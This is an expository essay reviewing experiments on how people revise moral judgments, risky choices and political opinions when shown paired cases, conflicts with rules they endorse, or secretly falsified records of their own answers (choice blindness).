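Showing two options side by side can also change what people pay attention to. *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* (Barak-Corren, Bazerman and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two job offers. One pays you and similar candidates $75,000 each. The other pays you $85,000 and similar candidates $95,000. People who see one offer at a time tend to rate the equal salaries more highly, but those who see both together tend to prefer the offer that pays them more.

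The researchers looked for a similar shift in the trolley problem, a family of dilemmas about a runaway rail vehicle. In the Divert case, a boxcar is heading for three workmen, and flipping a switch sends it down a side track, where it kills one man. In the Drop case, the boxcar is heading for five workmen, and flipping a switch opens a trapdoor under a large man, whose body slows the boxcar enough for the five to escape. In an experiment with 300 people, 75.5% of those who saw only Divert said they would flip the switch, compared with 41% of those who saw only Drop. Another group faced both emergencies at once, with time to flip only one switch, and 45% chose Drop, 37% did nothing and 18% chose Divert.

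A person can consistently approve of Divert and reject Drop. Many philosophers defend the doctrine of double effect, which can permit harm that a person foresees but does not intend, such as the death on the side track, but forbids using someone's death as the means of saving others. Earlier research had found that few people can state this principle. People find it much easier to say that one should save the most lives or not harm anybody, and Barak-Corren and colleagues think the joint display pushed people towards these two principles. In a second experiment, 62 people chose to do nothing. When asked for their next choice, 37 of them picked Drop and 20 picked Divert.

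The researchers take this as evidence that principles can shape moral judgments as people form them, as well as justify them afterwards. It is less clear that the judgments get better. Someone may have a good reason for treating the two cases differently but be unable to state it. A display that makes them look for a principle could lead them to replace a judgment they had reason to hold with one that is easier to explain.

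These choices are hard to compare because the joint version is a new dilemma. With time for only one switch, a person who diverts the boxcar leaves five others to die. They could approve of both acts separately and still choose Drop because it saves more people. A third experiment partly avoids this problem by asking 330 people how moral the acts were. People who saw only one case rated Divert at 6.0 out of 10 on average and Drop at 5.0. Those who compared the two favored Drop, but only by 0.45 points on a scale from −5 to 5.

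Sager and colleagues, in *Moral preference reversals*, found the same kind of reversal in six studies with 719 people. When participants considered two acts separately, they rated directly killing one person to save many as worse than indirectly killing one to save a few, but the ranking flipped when they considered the acts together. This happened even when the same people did both tasks. The researchers treat this as a violation of procedure invariance, the principle that Slovic used to argue that people construct their preferences. If that is right, a researcher who shows cases side by side is partly choosing which ranking people will report. This should be less of a problem for pairs of equivalent cases, since neither case offers more lives to save, but showing them together may still make some features stand out more.

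### Whether the principle or the case gives way

When people's judgments about two cases conflict, they can change either judgment, and their general values may stay the same. A conflict between a judgment about a case and a principle they endorse bears more directly on the values they report, because endorsing a principle is a way of reporting a value.

Schoenegger and Grodeck (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium Behaviour*, set up conflicts of this kind for 600 people using population ethics, the branch of ethics concerned with how many people should exist and how well off they should be. Participants endorsed as many general principles as they liked and then judged specific cases. For instance, someone might accept that a world with more total happiness is always better, but deny that a vast population of barely happy people is better than a smaller, thriving one. Whenever a participant's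 judgment conflicted with a principle they had endorsed, the researchers asked whether they wanted to revoke the principle, revise the judgment or leave the conflict unresolved.

Rawls allowed people to revise either their principles or their judgments about cases when the two conflicted. Participants gave up principles more often than they changed their judgments about cases, hence the title of the published chapter, *Concrete Over Abstract*. Some of them reported different values after seeing a conflict within their own answers, so this is one of the few experiments that address the main question directly.

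But everyone with a conflict got the same prompt, so the study can't rule out that some participants might have dropped a principle if the researchers had simply asked about it again. Many people who endorse an abstract statement about populations have probably never thought about it before. People had also made the case judgments more recently, and the cases are easier to picture, which could favor those judgments regardless of how well founded they were. Revoking one principle can also remove several conflicts, whereas revising a case judgment may remove only one.

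Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) found that considering a single dilemma can weaken people's support for a moral principle. In two experiments, they gave participants a dilemma in which maximising overall welfare required an act that an overwhelming majority judged inappropriate. That judgment conflicted with a utilitarian principle that participants otherwise strongly endorsed. After considering the dilemma, participants endorsed the principle less, and the change was still present several hours later.

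Several hours is long enough to show that people were not just reacting to the last thing on their screen, but it is a short time to hold a moral belief. People also revised the principle after working through a case, without seeing a score or summary of their earlier answers. So making a judgment may change what people say they value, even if no one shows them that judgment afterward.

If principles follow case judgments so readily, it matters which cases people see and in what order. Barak-Corren and colleagues point to several studies in which people judged it less permissible to divert a trolley after considering whether to push a man in front of it. In a 2012 study, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman found that the order of the cases affected professional philosophers about as much as other people. The order also influenced which general principles the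 philosophers later endorsed, so two philosophers with the same training could report different values because they had read the cases in different orders.

In a 2015 follow-up, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the scenario and other ways of describing it. This did not reduce the effects of order or wording, even among philosophers who said they were experts on the issue. Researchers disagree about how strong the evidence for such effects is. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) describes order effects as well established in moral psychology, while *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a review that also covers influences such as disgust, describes the evidence as real but not strong because of weaknesses in the methods.

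The philosophers' results count against the idea that careful people will correct themselves if they have time, but they are weaker evidence against feedback. An order effect is a difference between groups who read the cases in different orders. Someone who reads them in one order cannot see what they would have said in the other, and being told to reflect does not give them that information. In the experiment by Luptáková, Voorhoeve and Galizzi, by contrast, each participant could see both of their own conflicting judgments.

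### A comparison with estimates that can be wrong

Researchers can check whether people's price estimates move towards the right answer, which nobody can do for the judgments in these moral experiments. In *(De)Noise*, Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024) asked 643 Americans to estimate the listing prices of 30 New York apartments and then review their estimates in one of five ways. Everyone had practised on ten apartments whose prices they were told.

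People who reviewed the apartments one at a time changed 29% of their estimates. Another group reviewed 15 randomly drawn pairs and changed 44% of the estimates they saw again. Seeing their estimates in pairs made people more willing to change them, but neither group became significantly more accurate.

A third group did improve. They also reviewed 15 pairs, but these were pairs they had put in the opposite order from what a statistical model predicted most people would choose. For example, someone who had priced apartment A at $600,000 and apartment B at $900,000 might see that pair again if the model predicted that most people would consider A more expensive. The model was based on an earlier survey in which 800 other people compared apartments. Participants who reviewed these pairs changed 69% of the estimates they saw, and their average error across all 30 apartments fell by about $33,000.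 Telling a fourth group that they disagreed with most people made no significant difference, and their error fell by about $28,000. The largest improvement, about $105,000, was in a group that saw a computer's own price estimates.

The model flagged these pairs only because other people disagreed. Pricing A below B was not inconsistent by the person's own standards. The people who improved had therefore received an outside hint, even when nobody told them so. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggest that the explicit message was redundant because people could guess what most others would think once they saw the two apartments together. They recommend that future researchers look for conflicts among one person's own decisions, which would be much closer to the moral experiments.

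The participants also tended to price the apartments too low at first. A person could have ranked all 30 in the right order and still got every price wrong, and comparing their estimates with each other would not have revealed the error. Hare and Singer raised the same problem about moral views, but with apartment prices someone can measure the error.

The moral experiments give the correction account some support. In *Fallible but improvable*, people moved towards consistency even when the researchers hadn't mentioned it, and showing them a conflict made them do so more often. But they may not have been correcting anything, because someone with no firm view of either case could also give two matching answers on the second try, as the construction account would predict. Campbell and Kumar's model offers a way to tell these accounts apart, because it implies that people will keep the judgment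 they are more certain of. Researchers could ask people how confident they are in each answer before showing them the pair, and then see which answer changes.

The evidence for feedback in particular is much weaker. Most of the gain in consistency came from asking again and from the paired display, neither of which requires showing people their earlier answers. The correction account can explain this if people needed only to see the two cases together to recognise their mistake. But testing what a summary adds would require showing people their answers without pairing the cases, because a score or a set of weights does not identify which two judgments conflict.

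## Showing people that their choices break rules they accept

In *Fallible but improvable*, the researchers decided which cases were equivalent, so a participant who disagreed had no mistake to correct. Economists who study choices between gambles avoid this problem by asking people which rules they want their choices to follow, then showing them where their choices break those rules.

Economists call these rules choice axioms. They leave people free to be bold or cautious, and only restrict how one choice should fit with another. Transitivity is the simplest. Someone who chooses A over B, and B over C, should also choose A over C. Independence takes more explaining. It requires a person's choice between two gambles to stay the same when the experimenter mixes both of them with a third gamble in the same proportion. For gambles p, q and r, and any probability λ above zero:

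if p ≻ q, then λp + (1 − λ)r ≻ λq + (1 − λ)r

The symbol ≻ means that the person chooses the first gamble over the second.

Suppose someone prefers a certain $20 to an 80% chance of $30. They then draw from a bag of 100 tickets. Seventy-five pay nothing, and the other 25 pay whichever option the person picked before the draw. Picking the $20 now means a 25% chance of $20, and picking the gamble means a 20% chance of $30 (0.25 × 0.8). Independence requires the person to pick the $20 again, since the 75 losing tickets are the same either way. But people who see only the final percentages often switch to the 20% chance of $30.

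Anyone who switches has also departed from expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. In this theory, people assign a utility u to each outcome and choose the gamble with the highest average utility. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, the two choices imply:

first choice: u($20) > 0.8 × u($30)

second choice: 0.20 × u($30) > 0.25 × u($20), so 0.8 × u($30) > u($20)

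No utilities for $20 and $30 can satisfy both lines.

### Mistakes or preferences

In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais put a similar pair of problems to Leonard Savage, an American statistician whose theory included a version of independence. Savage's answers broke that rule, but after thinking it over he changed them, and he later wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais thought the original answers were reasonable.

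Their disagreement matters for anyone who gives advice. A financial adviser who steers people back to independence can help them if they broke the rule by mistake, but would be imposing someone else's idea of rationality if they have considered the rule and don't want to follow it.

*Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) describes a study, published in 1968, in which Kenneth MacCrimmon had business executives make choices, read arguments for and against several axioms, and discuss them with him for about half an hour. Most of the choices followed the axioms either at the start or after the discussion. But MacCrimmon may have unintentionally nudged the executives towards the axioms.

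In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky replaced the conversation with written arguments. They gave 29 people an argument against whatever they had chosen in Allais's problems, and the most common response was still to break the independence rule. In a second experiment, people read arguments for both sides before choosing. They rated the argument against independence as more convincing, yet in Allais's problem most of them chose as expected utility theory requires. So people's opinion of a rule may not match their choices, even when they give both within minutes. The first experiment was very small, and participants had no money at stake.

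### Letting people pick their own rules

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) wanted people to see a conflict between two of their own choices, without an expert telling them what was rational. They recruited 110 people, mostly Ohio State University students, and paid each of them according to one randomly picked decision.

In the first stage, participants saw 18 rules, which the researchers drew as coloured circles standing for unknown gambles. Six were standard axioms, including transitivity and independence. Another six were control axioms, each reversing the conclusion of a standard one. The reverse of transitivity, for example, was that someone who chooses A over B, and B over C, should choose C over A. The last six were meaningless rules that made these opposing pairs harder to spot. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it determine a choice or to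 make that choice themselves.

Next they chose between gambles in 33 problems, which the researchers had picked because people tend to break the axioms in them. Finally, the computer showed each participant every case in which their choices broke a rule they had selected. They could drop the rule, change their choices, do both or do neither.

About 85% of people selected any given axiom, compared with about 10% for the control axioms. People who selected an axiom were no better at following it. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had not selected it, a difference that could be due to chance.

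The table shows what people did about the conflicts, with figures from a later online experiment in which 500 people considered independence. The rows don't add up to 100% because some people made other changes.

| Rule that the choices broke | Conflicts | Left as they were | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% |
| All six control axioms | 124 | 33% | 35% | 20% |
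| Transitivity | 41 | 17% | 5% | 66% |
| Reverse of transitivity | 22 | 23% | 50% | 0% |
| Independence | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| Reverse of independence | 29 | 38% | 28% | 24% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| Reverse of independence, online | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% |

In the first row, people who resolved a conflict usually kept the rule and changed their choices, which taken alone supports Savage. But people also changed their choices to fit a control axiom in 20% of conflicts, although there is almost no reason to follow those rules. That 20% is a rough measure of how often people revise because they are confused, enjoy following rules or want to please the experimenter. Subtracting it from the rate for the real axioms leaves about 27 percentage points that the axioms' appeal might explain.

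This comparison would be unfair if the people who selected a control axiom were unusually careless, so Nielsen and Rehbeck looked at those who had selected both an axiom and its reverse. These people changed their choices to fit the axiom in 40% of conflicts and to fit its reverse in 19%. The gap is probably not just a difference between careful and careless participants.

The evidence is much weaker for independence. Online, people were exactly as likely to change their choices to fit the reverse of independence as to fit independence itself. Those who scored below average on a test of careful thinking changed their choices to fit independence about twice as often as they dropped the rule (36% against 17%), while those who scored above average did both about equally often. We would expect the opposite pattern if people changed their choices because they understood the rule better. Nielsen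 and Rehbeck suggest that some people use a rule to settle choices they find difficult, and one participant reported doing this.

### Whether risk attitudes change

People who revise their choices might also become more or less cautious. Benjamin and colleagues studied this by asking 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments, in which each outcome was a yearly amount to spend from age 65. The students faced the same decisions in several formats. For example, one screen might show a payoff as depending on two 50% chances in a row, and another as a single 25% chance.

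When a student chose differently in two formats, the researchers showed the student both answers and asked whether it made sense for them to differ. The student could then change one, both or neither. The researchers also showed pairs of answers that agreed, to see how often people switch just because someone asks them to reconsider. The 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later revised 46% of the conflicting pairs towards agreement, but only 1.9% of the matching pairs.

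This comparison shows that students were not switching their answers idly. It doesn't rule out demand effects, because for conflicting pairs, students read on the screen that they had chosen one option in one question "but" the other in another. The researchers later regretted using "but" because it hints at an error.

Students also explained many of their revisions. In 46% of cases, they said their original choice had been a mistake, as the correction account predicts. In another 38%, they said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both answers as support for the axioms, but the second sounds more like the construction account.

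The effect faded considerably between sessions. At the start, the average student had 1.1 sets of choices that ran in a circle, out of a possible three. This fell to 0.1 by the end of the first session but was back up to 0.8 at the start of the second. The researchers removed these circles by asking students to rank the options, and a ranking cannot contain a circle, so the fall within a session is limited evidence of a change in preferences. Comparing the two sessions gives better evidence of lasting preferences. Students' initial choices matched across sessions 68% of the time and their final choices 72% of the time, so reconsidering made their answers slightly more consistent between sessions.

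To estimate risk aversion, the researchers used a common formula for the utility of spending an amount c each year:

u(c) = c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

γ (gamma) measures caution. Someone with a γ of zero cares only about the average payoff, and someone with a higher γ will give up more money to avoid risk. (When γ is exactly 1, the logarithm of c replaces the formula.) The typical student's γ was about 0.67 at the start. For someone like that, an even chance of $150,000 or $72,000 a year is worth about the same as a guaranteed $106,000, so they should choose the gamble over a guaranteed $100,000.

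Reconsidering produced no systematic change in γ, though the estimates were imprecise. It did reduce the variance of the random error in students' choices by about 70%. The students also chose the riskier options somewhat more often as they went on. This can happen without a change in γ, because someone with a γ of 0.67 should take nearly all the gambles on offer, so most of their errors are choices that are too cautious. As they correct those errors, they take more gambles.

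A summary that only counts choices would not show this. In the kidney example, someone's count could rise from 12 to 15 out of 20 because they had become more accurate, even if they cared about life expectancy as much as before. But the result for γ depends on the formula being right, and students who already tolerated so much risk may have had little room to change.

### Why other experiments disagree

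Both of these experiments gave people a reason to move towards the axioms and hardly any reason to move away. In 2024, the economists Humphrey and Kruse repeated Slovic and Tversky's first experiment with 147 people and real money. Participants who had broken a version of the independence axiom read an argument for it, and those who had followed it read Allais's case against it. Of the 60 who had broken it, 32 followed it the second time, but 33 of the 87 who had followed it now broke it, so the number of people breaking it went from 60 to 61.

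If the experimenters had approached only the people who broke the rule, they would have reported that more than half corrected themselves. The full result suggests that many people had no firm view and went along with whichever argument they read. Still, the argument for the rule persuaded a larger share of its readers.

People can have good reasons to break even transitivity. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, give an example with three gambles that depend on the same random number from 1 to 100:

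| | 1 to 40 | 41 to 70 | 71 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| Gamble B | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| Gamble C | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Someone who hates regret might choose B over A, to avoid getting €5 when they could have had €14. They might choose C over B, to avoid getting €3 instead of €9. But they might choose A over C, because missing out on €24 would hurt most. These choices form a cycle, but the person could defend each one. In an earlier experiment with half these amounts in pounds, 21 of 100 people chose this way.

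Herweg and colleagues used gambles like these to test four axioms on 237 people in Bonn. The four included transitivity but not independence in its full form. They dropped the control axioms, which may have made the standard ones look good by comparison in Ohio, and called the rules "choice assistants". They also let everyone reconsider all their choices, including those that didn't conflict with a rule they had selected. On average, 61% of people selected each axiom, compared with 85% in Ohio.

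The researchers counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the axiom and following it, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the axiom and still breaking it. Of the violations that met either definition, 70% were intentional.

That figure probably overstates how many people had thought about a rule and rejected it. Someone who declined an axiom at the start, broke it and then clicked through the last stage without changing anything would count as breaking it intentionally. When Herweg and colleagues counted only people who had first selected the axiom, as Nielsen and Rehbeck had done, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom, from 73% to 43% for transitivity. Much of the disagreement between the two experiments therefore comes from whom the researchers counted. Showing which payoffs coincided seems to have mattered less.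 Another 112 people saw the gambles in Nielsen and Rehbeck's plainer format, and for the three axioms that they broke, most of the clear violations were still intentional.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed the original American data. They reproduced the published figures exactly, but objected that the original analysis treated several answers from one person as if they came from different people and gave more weight to axioms with more test questions. After correcting for these problems as far as they could, they found that people were still more likely to change their choices to fit the axioms than to fit the control axioms. But when they tested the six axioms separately, the difference was clear for only two, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The second is a different rule from independence, despite the name. It requires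 someone who picks A from A, B and C to pick A again when C is no longer available.

They found no clear difference for the other four axioms, but for some of these the data were unlikely to reveal one. For example, people's choices broke the reverse of one axiom only seven times. The result for independence is more informative because the online experiment recorded hundreds of conflicts.

Bayle and colleagues then ran a new online experiment on the irrelevant alternatives rule with 451 Americans. On average, people who had selected and broken the rule changed their choices to fit it in 21% of cases, compared with 7% for the control axiom. The difference is real, but both rates were lower than the 71% and 17% found on the same measure in the original laboratory data. The new participants may not have understood the rules well, since 51% selected the control axiom.

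Bayle and colleagues suggest that people correct violations of simple rules but fail to recognise violations of complicated ones. This could explain why independence does so badly in the American data, but not why so many people in Bonn broke transitivity and stood by their choices. The choice of gambles may explain the Bonn result. Bayle and colleagues point out that in two of the three American tests of transitivity, one option was clearly better than the others. Anyone who broke the rule in those tests had probably made a mistake, whereas the Bonn gambles gave people a reason to break it. Whether people correct themselves therefore seems to depend on both how well they understand the rule and what they would have to give up to follow it.

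### From gambles to moral values

In Ohio, people whose choices between gambles broke a rule changed those choices more than three times as often as they dropped the rule. In Schoenegger and Grodeck's population ethics experiment, by contrast, people gave up their moral principles more often than their judgments about cases. One likely reason is that few people care much about their choice between two similar gambles, whereas a moral case can provoke a conviction that people trust more than any general principle. Evidence from gambles may therefore lead us to overestimate how readily people will change a moral judgment to fit a rule.

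Transitivity probably carries over best. Someone who would give the kidney to Ann over Ben, Ben over Carl and Carl over Ann can see the problem without training, and someone has to receive the kidney. But they may have a reason for choosing this way if each comparison brings out a different consideration, as happens with regret in the three gambles. To find out whether the pattern is a mistake, researchers would need to ask the people who chose this way, and give those who chose consistently an equally good reason to reconsider.

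Consistency does not determine how much each value should count. A person who always gives the kidney to the younger patient satisfies transitivity, and so does one who always gives it to the older. The retirement experiment suggests that people who remove their inconsistencies may report much the same priorities as before, with less noise. But the students in that experiment were judging their own future spending. Nobody has shown that the weights people give to life expectancy or waiting time would stay as steady, and they might not if people construct them as they answer.

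## Telling people they gave answers they did not give

Researchers can use false feedback to help determine whether people who change their answers are correcting a mistake or just following the record in front of them. Since 2005, researchers, many at Lund University in Sweden, have used tricks from stage magic to give people false feedback without their knowledge. People often fail to notice that the feedback is false, an effect called choice blindness.

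### From photographs to moral principles

In the first experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them a photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a hidden second card to hand over the rejected face instead. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants missed 87% of these swaps at the time, and 70% remained undetected at the end of the experiment. Some people justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had. Others mentioned features missing from the photograph they were holding.

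Psychologists call such explanations confabulation, a term from psychiatry for when patients fill gaps in their memory with invented stories and believe them. Outside the clinic, confabulation is hard to identify because nobody else knows a person's real reasons. The swap removes that difficulty, since people cannot be reporting their reasons for a choice they did not make. Strandberg (2020) recalls in *The malleability of political attitudes* that before revealing the trick, the researchers asked participants whether they would notice if someone switched the photographs, and almost everyone said yes.

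In 2006, James Moore and Patrick Haggard objected that few people care deeply which of two strangers is more attractive, and suggested trying moral issues. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg did so with 160 people in a park in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). About half used a scale from 1 to 9 to rate their agreement with general moral principles, and the rest used it to rate positions on current controversies. The two-page questionnaire was on a clipboard, and some of the statements on the first page were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants folded that page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and uncovered the opposite statements beside the unchanged ratings. Someone who had strongly agreed that governments should not be allowed to monitor email on a large scale now appeared to agree just as strongly that they should.

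Participants then read three statements aloud, two of them reversed, and explained their ratings. To prevent misunderstanding, the experimenter first repeated what each rating implied. People corrected 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed positions on current issues. These figures include cases where they said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. 69% of participants missed at least one of their two reversals. The missed reversals had moved ratings by 4.4 points on average, more than half the length of the scale, so many of the original ratings were far from neutral. People missed 31% of the reversals even when their original rating was the most extreme possible. People can therefore fail to recognise false reports of their values as well as of their judgments about particular cases.

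The explanations sounded genuine. When independent raters tried to work out people's ratings from their arguments alone, explanations of reversed answers looked no different from explanations of real ones. Strandberg gives two examples from a later experiment. One woman had put her agreement with a tax on the rich at 93%. When she saw 15%, she explained that people who earn more "shouldn't get punished for that". One man had put his support for legal downloading of copyrighted material at 85%. When he saw 10%, he admitted that he downloaded things all the time and saw that this fitted badly with opposing it, but he defended the false answer out of concern for the incomes of people in the entertainment industry.

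### An altered score before an election

Shortly before Sweden's 2010 general election, the Lund researchers altered a summary as well as single answers. For *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) recruited 162 people in Malmö and Lund who planned to vote but had not yet done so. Participants marked on a 100-millimetre line whether they would vote for the left-wing or right-wing coalition and how certain they were. They then rated 12 policies on which the coalitions disagreed, such as raising petrol taxes or reopening the question of nuclear power.

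Meanwhile, the experimenter secretly filled in a second set of answers that favoured the other coalition, and stuck it over the participant's own. On average, this changed 6.8 of the 12 answers, by 36 millimetres each. Participants explained about four of the altered answers and corrected 22% of them. Nearly half of the participants corrected none, and only one suspected a trick.

The experimenter then laid a coloured transparency over the sheet, and the two of them counted how many answers favoured each coalition. The score, perhaps 10 to 2, was an individual summary like the "12 of 20" in the kidney example, except that participants helped add it up. For 92% of them, the score contradicted the voting intention they had stated at the start (or, if they were undecided, the way their real answers leaned). All of these people accepted the score as their own. After commenting on it, they marked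 their voting intention again.

Their marks moved by an average of 15.9 millimetres towards the coalition that the false score favoured. A control group of 47 people went through the same steps with their real answers and real score, and moved by 1.7 millimetres towards the coalition that score favoured. Because both groups received feedback, the comparison shows the effect of making it false. The control group's small shift does not show that accurate summaries have no effect, because most people's real scores presumably matched how they already planned to vote and gave them no reason to change.

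Random error slightly exaggerates the effect of false feedback. For anyone who had picked a side, the false score lay past the middle of the line, so random drift back towards the middle would count as following it. In the control group, the same drift would usually count as moving away from the score. But drift is unlikely to explain much of the 14-millimetre gap, because people made the two marks only minutes apart.

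The best-known figure from the study is that 48% of participants were willing to consider changing coalition. This includes 12% who were undecided both before and after the feedback, so it had not visibly changed them. About 35% changed category: about 10% switched from one coalition to the other, 19% went from supporting a coalition to being undecided, and 6% went from being undecided to supporting one. Another 10% moved at least 20 millimetres towards the false score without changing category.

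It is hard to tell how much of this came from the summary. Participants had already explained several false answers before they saw the score, which may have shifted their views. Those with more lopsided false scores moved further, as we would expect if the score itself mattered. But people who corrected several answers ended up with less lopsided scores, and they may have been harder to move anyway. About half of those who did not follow the score at all said they had a political identity or had always voted a certain way, so they seem to have had something outside the survey to check the score against.

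The effect on voting may not be reliable. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) used the method in Argentina, face to face and online, and found no change in voting intentions.

Participants in an American experiment also mostly accepted altered answers but showed no wider change. In *Depolarizing American voters*, Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020) approached people in and around New York during the week of the first 2016 presidential debate. The 122 people they analysed compared Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on 12 traits, such as experience and trustworthiness, by marking a line between the candidates' pictures. For 69 of them, the experimenter secretly moved most of the strong ratings closer to the middle. These participants corrected only 12% of the altered ratings they discussed.

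Each person then received a summary of whether most of their answers favoured Clinton, favoured Trump or fell in a middle zone labelled "open-minded". Only a quarter of the 69 had given mostly middle-zone answers, but after the alterations 97% appeared to have done so. When the experimenter asked why, 94% justified the score. One said that their parents had raised them to be open-minded. In the control group, 90% justified their real score.

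Yet when participants then rated each candidate's competence, the false score made no detectable difference. The average gap between the candidates was 53 points in the group with altered answers and 48 in the control group. An online version with 498 people also failed to change how much they favoured either candidate, though 72% had rationalised their new score. People can therefore defend a false summary without using it to answer the next question. One possible reason is that "open-minded" is a flattering label, which people may accept without taking it to mean much about themselves. They could also judge the candidates directly, without consulting their 12 ratings.

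### Whether the change lasts

In the Swedish election study, the final question came straight after the false score, but in other experiments researchers asked again later. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) had 40 people choose between pairs of faces, with some photographs swapped as before, and then choose from the same pairs again. People picked their original choice again 93% of the time when there had been no swap, but only 57% of the time after a swap.

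The experimenters decided at random which choices to swap. This answers Chen and Risen's objection that a choice may only reveal what someone already liked. For swaps that people missed, the figure was even lower, at 44%, but people may be more likely to miss a swap when they have no clear favourite. The 57% figure includes the swaps they noticed, so it is the fairer measure.

The researchers tested whether people had warmed to the rejected face just because they had looked at it for longer. They openly handed another 20 people some of the faces those people had rejected and let them look for ten seconds. This group stuck to their original choice 78% of the time, compared with 62% in a parallel group who believed they had chosen the rejected face.

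All this happened within one session. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) also found that people came to like faces they had been wrongly told they chose, but the effect was gone a week later.

Changes to political opinions were more lasting. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments with 140 and 232 people, recruited mainly at Lund University. Participants used a tablet to rate 12 policies on health, schools and the environment. They then went over four of their answers with an experimenter, two of which the tablet had moved across the midpoint of the scale. All participants read out each answer and said what it meant, and half also had to explain why they held that view. Participants could change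 any of the answers, and they corrected about half of the altered ones.

A few minutes later, and again after about a week, participants rated the same policies on paper, mixed with new ones. The table gives the average movement towards the false answer on a 100-millimetre scale, estimated from both experiments together.

| What people did with the false answer | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
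| Accepted it and read it out | 20 mm | 10 mm |
| Accepted it and argued for it | 30 mm | 20 mm |
| Corrected it after reading it out | 3 mm | 2 mm |
| Corrected it when asked for reasons | 4 mm | 2 mm |

After a week, 41% of the altered answers that people had accepted in the first experiment, and 47% in the second, were still on the opposite side of the midpoint from the person's original view. For answers the tablet had not altered, the figures were 12% and 17%.

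These numbers overstate the average effect of false feedback because they leave out the half of the false answers that people corrected, which tended to be the ones they felt most sure about. A fairer test compares all the altered answers with all the unaltered ones, since the tablet chose at random which answers to alter. By that measure, false feedback moved people's answers by 12 or 13 millimetres within minutes and by about 5 to 7 millimetres after a week. This is a small effect, though people had seen each false answer only once.

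The effect of arguing for a false answer needs the same caution. Participants who had to give reasons corrected about 55% of the false answers, compared with 45% for those who only read them out, so the answers they went on to accept may have been ones they cared less about. Across all the altered answers, corrected or not, people who gave reasons moved only about 3 millimetres further than the others in the first follow-up, which could be chance. Asking for reasons seems to help some people notice the error and make others more committed to it.

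Talking for longer was associated with a larger change among people who corrected a false answer, but not among those who accepted one. Strandberg and colleagues suspect that some of those who corrected an answer had started to argue for the false position before they realised they disagreed with it.

They also think that people who change their minds in this way are not being irrational. A person has a faint memory of their own answer and a clear record of a different one, and may reasonably give some weight to both:

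new answer = w × original answer + (1 − w) × answer shown

Here w is the weight on the original answer. Someone who answered 80, saw 25 and trusted both equally would now move halfway, to 52.5. In the first follow-up, the average change among people who accepted false answers was about that size.

### Who corrects a false answer

Strong views give people some protection against false feedback. In *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2019), the Lund researchers asked 118 participants about divisive issues, such as abolishing the Swedish monarchy, then moved answers to a random point on the other side of the scale, so 99% could become 1%. Participants corrected 58.4% of the altered answers, and were more likely to make a correction when their original answer was more extreme.

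Nothing else the researchers measured helped predict who would notice. They had asked participants how important each issue was to them, how committed they were to their view and how interested they were in politics. A week earlier, the researchers had measured how much participants liked to be consistent and how much they enjoyed thinking hard. In the election study, people who called themselves politically engaged or certain of their views missed as many alterations as everyone else.

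The results were slightly different in the two experiments with a one-week follow-up. In the larger one, people who were more confident about an answer were more likely to correct it, even after allowing for how extreme the answer was. So were people who did well on a short test of reflective thinking. In one of its questions, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, though the tempting answer is 10. People who check such answers may also check the ones attributed to them, or they may remember their ratings better.

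Most people who corrected an answer did not suspect that anyone had changed it. In the 2019 study, about a third said they had misread the question or the scale, another third blamed something external, such as a fault in the app, and the rest said they had changed their mind. This last group had moved back towards their original answer, so they were mistaken about their own past opinion even though they rejected the altered answer.

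### Weak opinions, politeness and memory

People may accept false answers partly because they had no real opinion to begin with. This fits Converse's idea of non-attitudes, and the protective effect of extreme answers suggests it is partly right. But people's answers were much steadier when nobody interfered. In the week-long experiments, 12 to 17% of unaltered answers had crossed the midpoint by the end, close to the 14% that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found for moral dilemmas. Most of these opinions were stable over a week, yet a false record still changed many of them.

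Participants might also notice the change and say nothing, out of politeness or embarrassment. The researchers tried to make objecting easy by saying they had no political agenda and by treating any error a participant corrected as an ordinary slip of the pen. Afterwards they asked increasingly pointed questions about whether anything had seemed odd, and many people were visibly surprised to learn of the trick. Politeness also cannot easily explain why opinions were still different a week later, though participants who had argued for a position aloud may have wanted to stay consistent when they returned to the same researchers.

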